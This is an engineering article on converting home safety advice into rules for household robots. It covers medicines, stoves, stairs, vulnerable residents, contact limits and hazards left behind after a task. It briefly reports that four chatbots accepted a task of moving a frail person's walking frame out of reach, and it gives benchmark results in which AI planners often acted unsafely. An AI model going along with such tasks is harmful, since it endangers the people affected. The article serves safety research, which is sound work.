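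Some advice is nearly a rule already. The US Department of Agriculture's *"Danger Zone" (40°F - 140°F)* tells people never to leave food out of refrigeration for more than two hours, or one hour if the air is hotter than 90°F (32°C). Bacteria can double in as little as 20 minutes, so two hours could allow six doublings, a 64-fold increase. A robot can time the food it has served, but if it finds a cooked chicken on the counter, it has to ask how long the chicken has been there.

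CPSC's *Childproofing Your Home* also gives a few numerical limits, such as four inches (10 cm) for window openings and 120°F (49°C) for water heaters. Most of the list is devices such as cabinet latches and stair gates. CPSC warns that these work only if people refasten them after use, so a robot should close every latch or gate it opens.

Other advice depends more on the home and the person. CDC's *Check for Safety* (2017), a fall-prevention checklist for older adults, includes questions about loose rugs and furniture in the way. The National Institute on Aging (2010) warns families that toiletries such as perfume may look and smell like food to a person with Alzheimer's disease.

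Before writing a rule, an engineer can take the advice as written and list the knowledge it assumes, the objects and places it refers to, a measurable threshold and the exceptions. The figures in the three rules below are illustrative.

### Medicines

CDC's *Put Your Medicines Up and Away and Out of Sight* mainly advises putting medicines "up and away and out of children's reach and sight." According to CDC, about 35,000 young children go to American emergency rooms each year after getting into medicines while an adult wasn't looking.

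To follow this advice, the reader must be able to recognise a medicine. University of Michigan's *Children and Opioids* (2024) notes that people may overlook eye drops and cough drops. CDC's *Up and Away Campaign Resources* adds that medicine can look like candy to a child. A robot could likewise mistake a loose tablet for candy in its camera images.

A household robot may find medicine on kitchen counters and at bedsides, where CDC says never to leave it, and in visitors' bags and coats. CDC leaves each family to walk around the house and choose a safe storage place, so someone needs to show the robot that place.

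A minimum shelf height is a poor threshold for storing medication and cleaners safely. The three-year-old in the example household can reach a little over 1.1 m from the floor, about 1.55 m from a chair and about 2 m if she climbs onto the worktop. A shelf higher than that would also be out of her grandmother's reach. CPSC's *Medication & Cleaner Storage Safety* (2026) recommends locked cabinets or high shelves, and a tester can check a lock more easily than whether a shelf is high enough.

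The main exception is when somebody has to take the medicine. *Medication Safety Tips* advises parents to take an open medicine with them if something interrupts them. The robot can't make the grandmother do that, but it can wait for the bottle and put it back. Some medicines, such as an asthma inhaler, may have to stay within the user's reach. The Up and Away campaign (2022) also suggests that grandparents set a daily reminder, because they will no longer see medicines they have put away.

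> The robot shall treat any tablet or capsule it cannot identify as medicine. It shall release medicine only into the hand of an adult the household has named, or into the locked medicine cabinet. After each dose, it shall wait for the container, return it to the cabinet and pull the door with 50 N of force to check the lock. It shall hang visitors' bags and coats at least 1.6 m above the floor. It shall remind the user when the next dose is due. The household may name emergency medicines that the robot must leave where they are.

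The wait could be long if the grandmother keeps the bottle on her lap, so the engineer would need to add a time limit after which the robot calls another adult.

### The zone around the stove

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American non-profit organisation, recommends a "kid-free zone" of at least 3 feet around the stove and places where people prepare or carry hot food and drink. Its children's checklist (NFPA, 2020) gives the distance as 3 feet or 1 metre and also applies it to pets.

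The checklist applies the zone "when a grown-up is cooking". A robot rule that copied this condition would not apply when the robot cooked by itself, or when the adult had finished but the burner was still hot. Temperature is a better condition. An engineer could start with the 49°C that CPSC gives for water heaters, but would need data on contact burns to set a figure for metal and glass.

The one-metre distance assumes that an adult is standing at the stove and can step in front of the child. A robot that takes four seconds to set a pan down gently would need 4.5 m of clear floor, as it did when handing over an open cup. Many kitchens are smaller than that, so a robot cooking alone needs a rule that covers the whole room.

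The zone around hot food also has to move with the robot. In a hallway 90 cm wide, the robot can't stay 1 m from a child as it passes, but an exception is reasonable if the food is in the closed carrier described earlier. Another exception applies when an adult is at the stove and can deal with the child if the robot gives a warning.

> The robot shall not switch on a burner or lift a hot pan while a child is in the kitchen, unless an adult is at the stove. If a child comes in while any part of the stove is above 49°C, the robot shall switch off the burners, put any pan it is holding at the back of the stove with its handle towards the wall, and call an adult. The robot shall carry hot food and drink only in the closed carrier.

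### Clutter on the stairs

The CDC checklist *Check for Safety* (2018) mentions papers, shoes and books, then advises, "Always keep objects off the stairs."

A person told to keep the stairs clear knows that this does not mean removing the carpet, the stair gate or a sleeping cat. An engineer writing the same rule for a robot has to list the fixtures that belong on the stairs and exempt them, along with people and animals. For other objects, a minimum height would miss a sheet of paper, which is thin but slippery. A minimum width of 2 cm would include paper and most toys, but not a small marble.

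A wheeled robot would find it difficult to always keep stairs clear. If each step is 18 cm high and 25 cm deep, an arm with an 80 cm reach can pick things up from about the first three steps. The robot has to report anything higher up, because if it leaned over from the top, it could fall down the stairs, possibly onto someone.

Families also leave things on the stairs on purpose. A father might tell the robot to put the laundry basket on the bottom step so that he remembers to take it up. Under the CDC's advice, the robot should refuse, but it could offer to put the basket beside the stairs. The advice also applies to the robot itself, which must not park in the way.

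> The robot shall not put anything on the stairs. It shall not park or put anything in the walking path within 1 m of the top or bottom step. If it detects a loose object at least 2 cm wide on the stairs, it shall remove the object if it can do so from the floor below. Otherwise, it shall tell an adult within one minute.

### What the advice leaves out

All three rules depend on who is in the house. A seven-year-old cousin can reach places that the three-year-old can't, and a shelf that puts tablets out of both children's reach may put them out of the grandmother's too. Prince William County (2020) advises families living with Alzheimer's disease to recheck the home as the person's behaviour and abilities change. A robot could ask the family to confirm its list of people and storage places every few months and whenever someone comes to stay.

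Most safety advice also assumes a reader with working senses. Someone who turns a gas knob without lighting the burner will probably smell the gas, and someone who touches a hot pan lets go. A robot without a gas detector or a temperature sensor could carry on in either case. The engineer has to add the missing sensor or keep the robot away from the appliance.

Home safety advice for people with dementia is useful here because it relies less on the person's judgement. The Alzheimer's Association recommends using appliances that shut themselves off, covering the stove knobs, and turning off the gas when nobody is using the stove. It also recommends discarding decorative fruit that someone might mistake for food, which would also prevent a robot from making the same mistake when preparing a snack.

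Like injury records, the advice rarely covers acts that no adult would attempt. Parents need reminding to turn pan handles towards the back of the stove, but they already know not to pass a pan of boiling water over a child's head. The CDC tells parents never to call medicine candy, because some parents do it to get a child to take a dose, but it doesn't warn them against storing loose tablets in the sweet jar when the packet is torn. A robot told to tidy up could put the tablets there without breaking a rule copied from a leaflet about cabinets and counters.

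### How well the advice works for people

A rule based on safety advice is only as well supported as the advice. Parents often agree with safety advice but don't follow it. Safe Kids Worldwide's *Simple Steps to Safe Medicine Storage* reports that 9 in 10 parents think it is important to store all medicine up high and out of reach after every use, but nearly 7 in 10 don't do so.

*Home safety education and provision of safety equipment for injury prevention* (Kendrick et al., 2012), a Cochrane review, pooled studies of safety advice for families. Families who received such help had 1.53 times the odds of storing medicines out of reach. If three in ten families did so without help, about four in ten would do so with it. Injury rates were 11% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 22% reduction to a 1% increase. The review found a lack of evidence that the programmes reduced burns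 or poisonings.

The studies tested the effect of giving families safety advice or equipment. Many families did not change their habits, so the results do not show that locking up medicine is useless. A robot that returned every bottle to the cabinet would not depend on families changing their habits, at least for the bottles it handled, but how many poisonings it would prevent is unknown.

The evidence on falls is stronger. The Cochrane review *Environmental interventions for preventing falls in older people living in the community* (Clemson et al., 2023) found that reducing hazards in the home lowered the rate of falls by 26%. The reduction was 38% among people at higher risk, such as those who had recently fallen or needed help with everyday activities, but there was no reduction among people not selected for their risk.

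Clearing the stairs is therefore most likely to help the grandmother if she has already had a fall. However, a manufacturer could not claim that its robot prevents 38% of falls, because that result comes from programmes that typically combined a home assessment with several changes, such as better lighting and handrails, and does not apply to clearing the stairs alone. The 3-foot zone around the stove is a sensible starting point, but neither review reports an effect for it, and there is little evidence for the exact distance.

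### AutoRT's constitution and its successors

A developer can give a language model a few general rules to apply instead of converting advice item by item. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *AutoRT*, using a fleet of one-armed wheeled robots in four office buildings. One model described what a robot saw. A language model suggested tasks and was then prompted again to reject unsuitable ones. Both prompts contained a written "robot constitution".

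The constitution began with an adaptation of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In this version, a robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first law, and must obey people unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Ahn and colleagues removed Asimov's ban on allowing harm through inaction because their robots could do so little. They put self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Further rules banned tasks that involved living things, sharp objects or electrical objects, needed two arms, or required lifting anything heavier than a book.

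The researchers tested the rules in five scenes containing people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, 9 of 50 suggested tasks were safe and feasible, compared with 35 of 50 when it was in the first prompt. When it was also in the second prompt, 30 tasks remained, of which 25 were acceptable.

In a separate sample of 64 scenes, the researchers judged 31 of 259 suggested tasks unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The robots' remote operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that putting instructions in a prompt does not guarantee they will be followed. They also removed dangerous objects from the rooms, made the robots pause if the force on their joints was too high, and kept robots in a supervisor's sight unless barriers surrounded the work area.

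These rules suited robots collecting training data in offices. In the example household, the ban on sharp objects would stop the robot from clearing knives from the dinner table, and the ban on tasks involving people would stop it from handing the grandmother her tea. But no specific rule would stop it from leaving the tea on a low table. To apply "may not injure a human being" there, the model would have to predict that a child might pull the cup over. Without the clause about inaction, the robot also would not have to move a cup that somebody else had left there.

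Sermanet and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with the generated constitutions described in the previous section. With the best of these, a model agreed with people's judgements only 84.3% of the time. Amending the rules to handle counterexamples raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. For example, a strict ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amendment adds the idea of minimising harm.

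The amended rules tend to become more general, which helps a model deal with unfamiliar situations but makes the rules harder to test. An inspector can measure whether a robot parked within 1 m of the stairs, but to judge whether it minimised harm, the inspector must first decide what harm was likely and what else the robot could have done. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that developers could also draw rules from ISO safety standards, and say that people should review and edit a constitution before using it.

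They also proposed, but did not build, a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction against the constitution before it reached the robot's body. They warn that it would need trustworthy camera images and other inputs.

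## Children, frail older people and people with dementia who do not operate the robot

Home safety advice relies on an adult to read it and act for everyone else in the house, and risk assessment relies on the user in a similar way. The father in the example household has probably looked at the manual. He knows what the robot is about to do because he told it to, he can tell it to stop, and he benefits from the task because he gets his tea. The visiting three-year-old has none of these advantages and had no say in whether a robot was in the room.

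An April 2026 ISO working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots notes that an employer can train everyone who comes near a machine in a factory and keep the public out, whereas people of "any age or ability" may use service robots.

### What the general guides ask for

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for committees that write safety standards. It defines a vulnerable consumer as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, a physical or mental condition, or a lack of access to safety information. A healthy adult guest who has never seen the robot's manual arguably fits this definition too. The guide's procedure starts with identifying the likely users, including vulnerable consumers "and others affected by the product", so people who never operate the robot belong in the analysis from the first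 step.

ISO/IEC's 2014 guide to child safety, *Safety aspects* (Guide 50), describes the term "misuse" as misleading for children, because climbing on things and poking fingers into them are normal behaviour. It also warns that a risk adults tolerate may not be tolerable for a child, and that a measure that protects adults can endanger children, as passenger airbags do. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in 2023, so it is still current.

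For older people and people with disabilities, ISO/IEC refer committees to Guide 71, which covers accessibility. Neither Guide 50 nor Guide 71 gives detailed advice on children with disabilities, and ISO/IEC recommend consulting specialists about these children.

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 does not make any of the three guides part of its requirements, but it does include IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances. Appliance manuals written to that standard commonly warn that people with reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities need supervision or instruction to use the product. This warning works tolerably well for a kettle, which stays where it is put, but a robot can drive up behind someone who is not using it.

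The draft warns that the body dimensions in ISO 15534, like the approach speeds in ISO 13855 mentioned earlier, may not fit elderly people and children. ISO attaches no such warning to ISO 13854, which gives the minimum gaps needed to avoid crushing parts of the body. A manufacturer should probably check those figures as well, because a three-year-old may get her whole hand into a 25 mm slot that admits only an adult's fingers.

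### The same bump for four people

Suppose the grandmother's brother, who has dementia but is steady on his feet, comes to stay for a week. The robot bumps into someone while driving through the living room at 0.3 m/s. The table lists the risk scores for each of four people the robot might hit, using the Aichi Prefecture formula and the ISO 13849-1 risk graph, both described earlier. All the ratings are illustrative. Exposure is set at 3 and the probability of a bump at 2 for all four people.

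| Person | Worst likely injury | Chance of avoiding it | Aichi score | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Bruise | Good | 1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 6, no action needed | b |
| Brother with dementia | Bruise | Poor | 1 × (3 + 2 + 3) = 8, acceptable under conditions | c |
| Three-year-old | Fall that needs first aid | Poor | 2 × (3 + 2 + 3) = 16, unacceptable | c |
| Grandmother | Broken hip | Poor | 4 × (3 + 2 + 3) = 32, unacceptable | e |

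The possibility of avoidance is poor in three of the rows, for different reasons. The grandmother may see the robot coming and understand what it is doing, but she can't step aside in time. Her brother is able to move but may not realise that he should. The child might run towards the robot. Averaging over the household would hide all of this. Unless the robot can reliably tell these people apart, its collision protection has to meet level e for everyone.

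Information for use loses most of its value for people who do not operate the robot. Guide 50 distinguishes active strategies, which protect people only if they do something, from passive ones, which work without their help and are more likely to succeed. A warning tone is an active strategy, and so is an instruction to keep children out of the room, because an adult has to remember it. A closed carrier is a passive strategy as long as it stays closed. Engineers should therefore score the risk to these people as if the robot had no manual or warning tone.

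### Children

According to ISO/IEC, children cannot assess the risk in a situation until they understand cause and effect, at around age seven or eight. Teaching influences children before that age, but designers should not rely on it. Parents are not a reliable safeguard either, because they often misjudge what a child can do at a given age.

Guide 50 lists the ages at which each kind of exploration peaks. Putting body parts into objects peaks from six months to ten years, and testing the limits of objects peaks from three to ten. The stability requirement from the HAZOP section is too weak for the older children in this second range. It had the robot withstand a sideways pull of 110 N, a figure based on a 15 kg child. A seven-year-old cousin weighing 23 kg could exceed that by leaning back with half her weight, which gives about 113 N.

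Young children have large, heavy heads for their size, so they topple easily and often land on their heads. A child can slide feet first through an opening that then traps her head. If the robot has an open shelf or a large carrier, the designer has to consider that a child may climb into it.

ISO/IEC also call children "invisible" because they are small and turn up where adults don't expect them. Robots can miss them too. If a camera is 1.2 m above the floor and its view extends 30° below the horizontal, it can see the top of a standing child's head, at 95 cm, only when she is more than about 43 cm away. If she is sitting with her head 55 cm above the floor, the blind zone grows to about 1.1 m, almost the full 1.2 m the robot needs between itself and a running child.

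> The robot shall not start to move until it has checked for people sitting or lying within 1.5 m of its base. A rod 5 mm thick shall not fit into any gap that changes size as the robot moves. No opening shall let a small child's body through but not the child's head.

### Contact limits measured on working adults

Designers will probably look to the industrial specification ISO/TS 15066 for limits on how hard the robot may touch someone. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces those limits to earlier German recommendations and a University of Mainz study of pain.

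The Mainz researchers placed volunteers on a testing bench and pressed a small, square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the body, three times each. The force rose steadily until the volunteer pressed a button to signal pain. DGUV, the German accident insurance body, paid for the work and describes the procedure in *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports pain thresholds for 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66. Of these, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers, and both groups had higher thresholds than the rest. At the pad of the index finger, the median threshold was 58 N, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 N or less. Age made little difference between 18 and 66, but this result cannot be extended to a toddler or a woman of 85. DGUV also cautions against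 applying the thresholds to sick people.

Other pain research has similar gaps. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* recruited adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded those with chronic diseases that might affect the results, including diabetes, high blood pressure and musculoskeletal disease. These criteria are sensible for a study that deliberately causes pain, but they leave out many of the people a care robot will touch.

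The limits also have a narrow technical scope. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* says that the pressure limits apply only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body. Slides by the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) state that the limits do not allow any impact to the head or neck. A factory engineer can often comply by keeping the arm low, but in a living room, an arm at an adult's hip height is level with the three-year-old's head.

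When ISO revised its industrial robot standard in 2025, it took over the contact limits unchanged. Zanella and colleagues show how to turn them into a speed. They treat the robot and the person as two masses with a spring between them, representing the soft tissue. If the tissue tolerates a force *F* and has stiffness *k*, the highest permissible speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*kμ*), where *μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

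Here *m*<sub>R</sub> is the effective mass of the robot and *m*<sub>H</sub> that of the body part it hits. If an adult's chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, and tolerates 280 N in a brief impact, a 30 kg robot may travel at up to about 0.43 m/s.

If a 15 kg child replaces the adult and nothing else changes, the permitted speed rises to 0.56 m/s, because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily and its tissue absorbs less energy. A designer who used the child's weight but kept the adult's force limit would therefore make the robot faster around children. If the child tolerated only half the force, the permitted speed would fall to 0.28 m/s, slightly below the speed of the tea robot. Choosing between these speeds requires a force limit for the child.

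### Crash tests with a child dummy

Researchers can't test toddlers' pain thresholds by pressing plungers into them, so they use substitutes. The bibliography of *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database (2026)* includes a 2013 conference paper that estimated injuries to children hit by mobile robots from car-accident data. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, used dummies instead. They drove a mobility device into an adult dummy and a child dummy. The child dummy was 1 m tall and weighed 15 kg, very close to the three-year-old in the example.

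The device weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger, and the results in the table are for the device with the passenger. The head injury criterion is a score calculated from how sharply the head accelerates, and the car industry accepts values up to 500.

| Speed | Child's head injury criterion | Adult's risk of a broken shin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 14.9% |
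| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 33.2% |

At the highest speed, a blow to the child's chest carried a 32% risk of serious injury with the 60 kg device and a 51% risk with the 133 kg device. The researchers found no significant risk of serious chest injury at the two lower speeds.

This is somewhat reassuring for a robot that drives at 0.3 m/s, but the researchers' simulation of head impacts predicted concussion in small children at only 0.15 m/s. That is hard to reconcile with the very low score for the dummy's head at 1.0 m/s, so a manufacturer should not rely on either result alone. The dummies also could not show internal brain injuries, and data on chest injuries in young children are scarce.

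The risk of injury depends on the relative speed of the child and the robot. In the simulation, the risk of a skull fracture in children reached 5% at 1.41 m/s. A child running at 2 m/s exceeds that speed even if the robot is standing still, so limiting the robot's speed cannot bring the collision below it. Soft surfaces can reduce the harm. Rubber covers cut the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82% in the simulation. Making the robot a few kilograms lighter would help little, since mass had hardly any effect above 20 kg.

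> Every surface between 40 cm and 130 cm above the floor that a person can run into shall have a rubber or foam cover.

### Frail older people

A fall after a collision can cause worse injuries than the robot's impact. When Paez-Granados and Billard's child dummy fell onto concrete, its head hit the ground hard enough in 7 of 14 trials to make serious injury more likely than not. The same happened in one of three trials with the adult dummy. Lower collision speeds did not make these falls much safer. Because a dummy cannot catch itself, the tests do not measure how often a push leads to a fall, but the researchers point out that an older person with limited mobility may fall when a young person would regain their balance.

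A light push can make a standing person fall. Suppose the grandmother weighs 55 kg and stands with her weight 8 cm behind her toes. A steady push from behind, 1 m above the floor, tips her forward at about 43 N (55 × 9.8 × 0.08 / 1) unless she takes a step. That is less than the median force at which the Mainz volunteers felt pain in a fingertip, so a robot could comply with every pain limit and still knock her over and break her hip. The Mainz study could not have detected this risk because the volunteers were on a bench with the test point held in place.

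The robot can make a frail older person fall without touching her. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a close, rapid approach can startle people. Someone who flinches while holding a walking frame with both hands has little else to steady herself with. The robot can also park where she has to step around it, or tidy the frame away. All four chatbots in the study by Azeem and colleagues accepted that last task.

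Paez-Granados and Billard multiply fracture risk by 1.89 for women over 70, which would raise the 7.7% in the table to about 15%. Older skin can also tear when something drags across it, and limits for pressing straight into the body do not cover this. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* includes thresholds for dragging contact on the hand and finger, but they come from tests on pig tissue and would still need validation for thin, elderly skin.

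> Within 1.5 m of a standing person, the robot shall drive no faster than 0.2 m/s and shall not approach them from behind. If its bumper registers more than 15 N, it shall stop and stay where it is until the person has moved away. It shall not park between a person and their walking aid, or move the aid out of their reach.

The robot stays still after contact with a person because they may be leaning on it, and backing away would remove their support.

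### People with dementia

The brother is physically the most capable of the three, and much of the danger comes from what he believes about the robot. His niece explains it to him on Monday, but by Tuesday he may have forgotten and react as if he had never seen it. Safety engineers therefore can't count on him getting used to the robot, as they often do with other people.

He may also take the robot for a person, especially if it speaks and has an arm, and pull on the arm to get out of a chair. The robot from the earlier examples resists tipping with a moment of about 59 newton-metres, so if its hand is 40 cm outside its wheels, a downward force of about 147 N will tip it over. That is about a fifth of the weight of a 70 kg man. If the arm gave way gently, as required for sideways pulls during a handover, the robot would stay upright but the man could fall. The designer has to widen the base,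 or keep the arm folded whenever the robot is beside a seated person and has nothing to hand over.

Warnings can fail even when a person with dementia hears and understands every word. A voice that says "careful, hot" about a cup may make them turn to look for the speaker, and they may have forgotten the cup by the time they turn back. They may also forget what a printed label said, and a flashing light doesn't help if they have forgotten what it means.

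Another problem is that he can give the robot instructions, even though his family does not consider him its operator. He might ask it for tablets he has already taken, or to open the front door at three in the morning because he is late for work. Both are ordinary requests from an adult, and asking him to confirm them would not make them safer.

A rule that simply ignored him would be unsafe as well, since he might be asking for help after a fall. The designer can instead separate requests that could hurt him from those that could not:

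> The robot shall act on "stop" and on calls for help from anyone. It shall not give out a medicine before the next dose is due, whoever asks. If a person on the household's list asks it to open an outside door at night, it shall not open the door and shall call a named adult. It shall never block a door or hold on to a person to keep them inside.

The last sentence matters because there could be a fire, and because he is an adult and the robot is not his guard. It leaves a risk that he will open the door himself.

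### What carers know that engineers do not

The people who look after the brother know that he hides tablets in his cardigan and is most restless at dusk. An engineer could work through every guide word without learning either fact. Guide 51 includes feedback from end users among the knowledge that a standards committee needs. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* reports that the engineers' institution IMechE has urged the British government to prioritise robots that users and care professionals help design.

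The CHIRON and mammography robot projects, described earlier, consulted care providers and clinical staff to describe the setting and the task. Hazards missing from such a description tend to be left off the worksheet too.

An engineer might ask a carer to go through an ordinary day hour by hour and describe where each person would be, what they would be holding and what they would do if the robot appeared. The answers could correct the exposure and avoidance ratings, which an outsider mostly guesses. People with dementia can also contribute, for instance by showing how they react when a robot enters the room, but a researcher would have to watch for distress and could not rely on consent given the day before.

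Carers can also recognise harm that is not an injury. *Scoping an industry safety standard for robots in health and social care*, a British project led by Christopher Harper, argues that safety must cover a robot's advice and assistance as well as its mechanics. It found no standard for the quality of care a robot gives. A robot may meet ISO 13482 even if the grandmother loses the strength to stand because it brings her everything she asks for.

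### Whether to keep the robot away from them

The simplest protection is to stop the robot whenever a vulnerable person is near. Some would go further and keep household robots out of vulnerable people's homes for now. Flaig's *Robots are nearly ready to provide home care* reports on the same IMechE study under a headline saying that robots should not be allowed to do so yet, and stresses the dignity and privacy of vulnerable users. According to Loughborough University's summary, standards for industrial and hospital robots are a poor fit for homes with children, pets and untrained people. The study covers socially assistive robots, in which it includes talking companions and smart speakers. A robot with an arm that can carry a hot drink would seem to need at least as much caution.

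Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, argues that many older people want to keep living at home and that robots could help them do so, provided the robots adapt safely. A robot that stops 1.2 m from an older person cannot hand them anything, and Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot designed only to avoid contact may stop or withdraw so often that it becomes useless.

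Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the robot. If she would fetch her own tea four times a day and fall once in 5,000 trips, keeping the robot away from her would lead to about one fall every three and a half years. The robot is safer if it causes a comparable fall less than once in 5,000 deliveries, and a manufacturer would need about 15,000 deliveries without a fall to show this with 95% confidence. Both sides could accept that test in principle, but the figure of 5,000 is invented and the real one would differ from person to person.

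The comparison works for the grandmother because she both bears the risk and gets the tea. It does not justify any extra risk to the three-year-old, who gets nothing from the delivery. The robot can wait in the kitchen while the child plays on its route, which only delays her grandmother's tea.

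## Hazards that remain after the robot has finished a task

A deferred hazard is a dangerous condition that a robot leaves in the home and that can injure someone after the task has ended. For example, a robot that keeps well away from the three-year-old all afternoon can still cause her to be hurt later by leaving the father's tea on the low table.

### Five kinds of deferred hazard

Deferred hazards differ in what makes them dangerous later. The delays in this table are illustrative.

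| What makes it dangerous | Example | Delay | Person most exposed | Cue for a resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object within someone's reach | Pills on a low table | Minutes to days | Three-year-old | The pills are visible, but easy to overlook among cups and toys |
| A process still running | A pan of oil on a lit burner, an open tap | A few minutes | Everyone at home | Smell, smoke, the sound of water |
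| A changed route | A cord, a wet floor, a moved chair | Until someone next walks there | Grandmother | A cord shows in daylight; a wet floor may not show at all |
| Slow decay | Cooked chicken on the counter | Two hours or more | Whoever eats it | Often none, since the food can look and smell normal |
| A missing safeguard | An open stair gate | Until the child finds it | Three-year-old | Only someone near the gate can see it |

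The delay for the pan follows from a model that ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *HomeLoop*, a simulated home for testing robot planners. The temperature of a heating pan approaches its final value with a time constant of 250 seconds:

*T*(*t*) = *T*<sub>end</sub> − (*T*<sub>end</sub> − *T*<sub>start</sub>) e<sup>−*t*/250</sup>

If the oil starts at 20°C, heats toward a steady 500°C and has an ignition temperature of 370°C, it catches fire after about five and a half minutes. In the simulation, the smoke alarm sounds 170 seconds before ignition, so a resident who waits for the alarm has less than three minutes to reach the stove.

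The residents are also less likely to go back and check. Someone who turns on a tap may remember it a minute later, but if the robot turned it on, nobody in the family will have that memory. Long delays also make it harder to trace an injury to its cause. If the grandmother trips at 3 a.m. over a chair that the robot moved at 9 p.m., the manufacturer may never hear that its robot was involved.

### Why methods centred on contact and motion overlook them

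Once the robot has parked, it counts as safe under ISO 13482, and an FMEA of its parts would miss any hazard the robot leaves behind because no part has failed. A resulting injury also follows someone else's act, such as a child opening a pill box, so an analyst may dismiss it as a supervision problem.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that an accident model's assumptions shape the analysis and therefore its results. An analyst who pictures an accident as a robot hitting a person will examine the robot's path and end the analysis where that path ends.

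STPA handles deferred hazards better because it can treat the state of the home as a hazard. But its tables are built around commands, and many deferred hazards come from a missing command, such as one to close the gate. The analyst will find these hazards only by treating the planner as still in control after the task is over.

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) does include a hazard that depends on what someone else does after the robot has finished. In its example, a humanoid in a kindergarten puts a can 2 cm from the edge of a table, and the can falls when a child runs past and bumps the table. The remedy is a 10 cm safety margin. This is sensible protection against a bump, but not against a child who wants the can, because the child could reach about half a metre.

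Hazards can also remain when a robot stops a task early. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that the robot may still be holding a load or be responsible for a process it started. For example, a robot that refuses to serve soup after lighting the burner still has to turn the burner off.

### Reason's latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason described a similar pattern in accidents in complex organisations. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* explains that he distinguished active failures, made by people such as pilots and nurses, from latent failures, made by managers and regulators. Active failures affect safety immediately, while latent failures, often called latent conditions, weaken the organisation's defences and cause harm when they combine with active failures.

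Reason compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in each slice open and close at random, and a hazard reaches its victim when all the holes line up.

An open stair gate is a hole of this kind. Suppose the robot leaves the gate open after 1% of its trips to pick up toys from the bottom steps. The playroom door is open 20% of the time, and the father is out of earshot 10% of the time. If these are independent, all three coincide after one trip in 5,000. However, the robot probably tidies the stairs when the adults are busy elsewhere. If the father is out of earshot half the time when the gate is open, all three coincide after one trip in 1,000.

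The comparison is imperfect, because Reason's latent failures begin with decisions made far from the accident, whereas the robot leaves the gate open itself. The manufacturer's decision to sell a robot without a rule about gates would be a closer match. The triggers also differ, because training might prevent a nurse from giving the wrong drug, but a toddler who climbs the stairs is behaving normally. The designer therefore has to make sure the robot does not leave the gate open.

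*Immediate fall prevention* applies Reason's model to falls among older adults. It argues that nobody can anticipate every accident, but knowing the latent conditions can help keep the gaps in a system's defences from lining up. This makes the designer's job more manageable, since the robot doesn't have to predict who will trip over a cord if it can recognise a cord across a hallway.

### Tests of precautions before, during and after a task

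*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planners take precautions at the right time. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, controlled a simulated robot in 161 household scenarios with 388 risks. At each step, the model received pictures of the room and chose one of 18 skills.

Each risk has a trigger, which is a risky action, and a condition the robot has to meet to make that action safe. Some conditions apply before the action, such as cleaning a plate before putting an apple on it. About three-quarters apply afterwards, such as turning off a stove that the robot has turned on.

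| Model | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Precautions taken before | Precautions taken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |

The models did much better with hazards that remained after a task than with earlier ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out what to turn off from the written record of its actions, whereas it has to spot the earlier hazards in the images.

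The scores in the last column are of little use for assessing the risk from pills on a low table. Most of the conditions behind them require the robot to undo something it has just done, such as by closing a cabinet it opened. Lu and colleagues tested secure storage of knives and cleaning chemicals, and drying a wet floor, only by checking whether the models mentioned the risk before planning. A hazard that the robot never touches doesn't trigger any of the conditions, and no people move around in the simulation. One of the principles recommends low surfaces for heavy or fragile objects so that they can't fall on anyone, but this could endanger the three-year-old by putting a drinking glass within her reach.

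*EMBGuard* (2026) uses IS-Bench to test a guardrail that checks whether the robot's next action is safe, but only on the 59 tasks with conditions that apply before an action. Such a guardrail cannot correct a robot that has stopped with the gate open, because there is no next action to reject.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) checked the final state more thoroughly. Its 243 tasks, described in text, have an average of 12 hazards each. About five arise during the task and seven remain afterwards, such as an open fridge or a burner still on. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the tasks but only 36% safely. With safe examples, written guidelines and a chance to revise its plan, it completed 78% safely.

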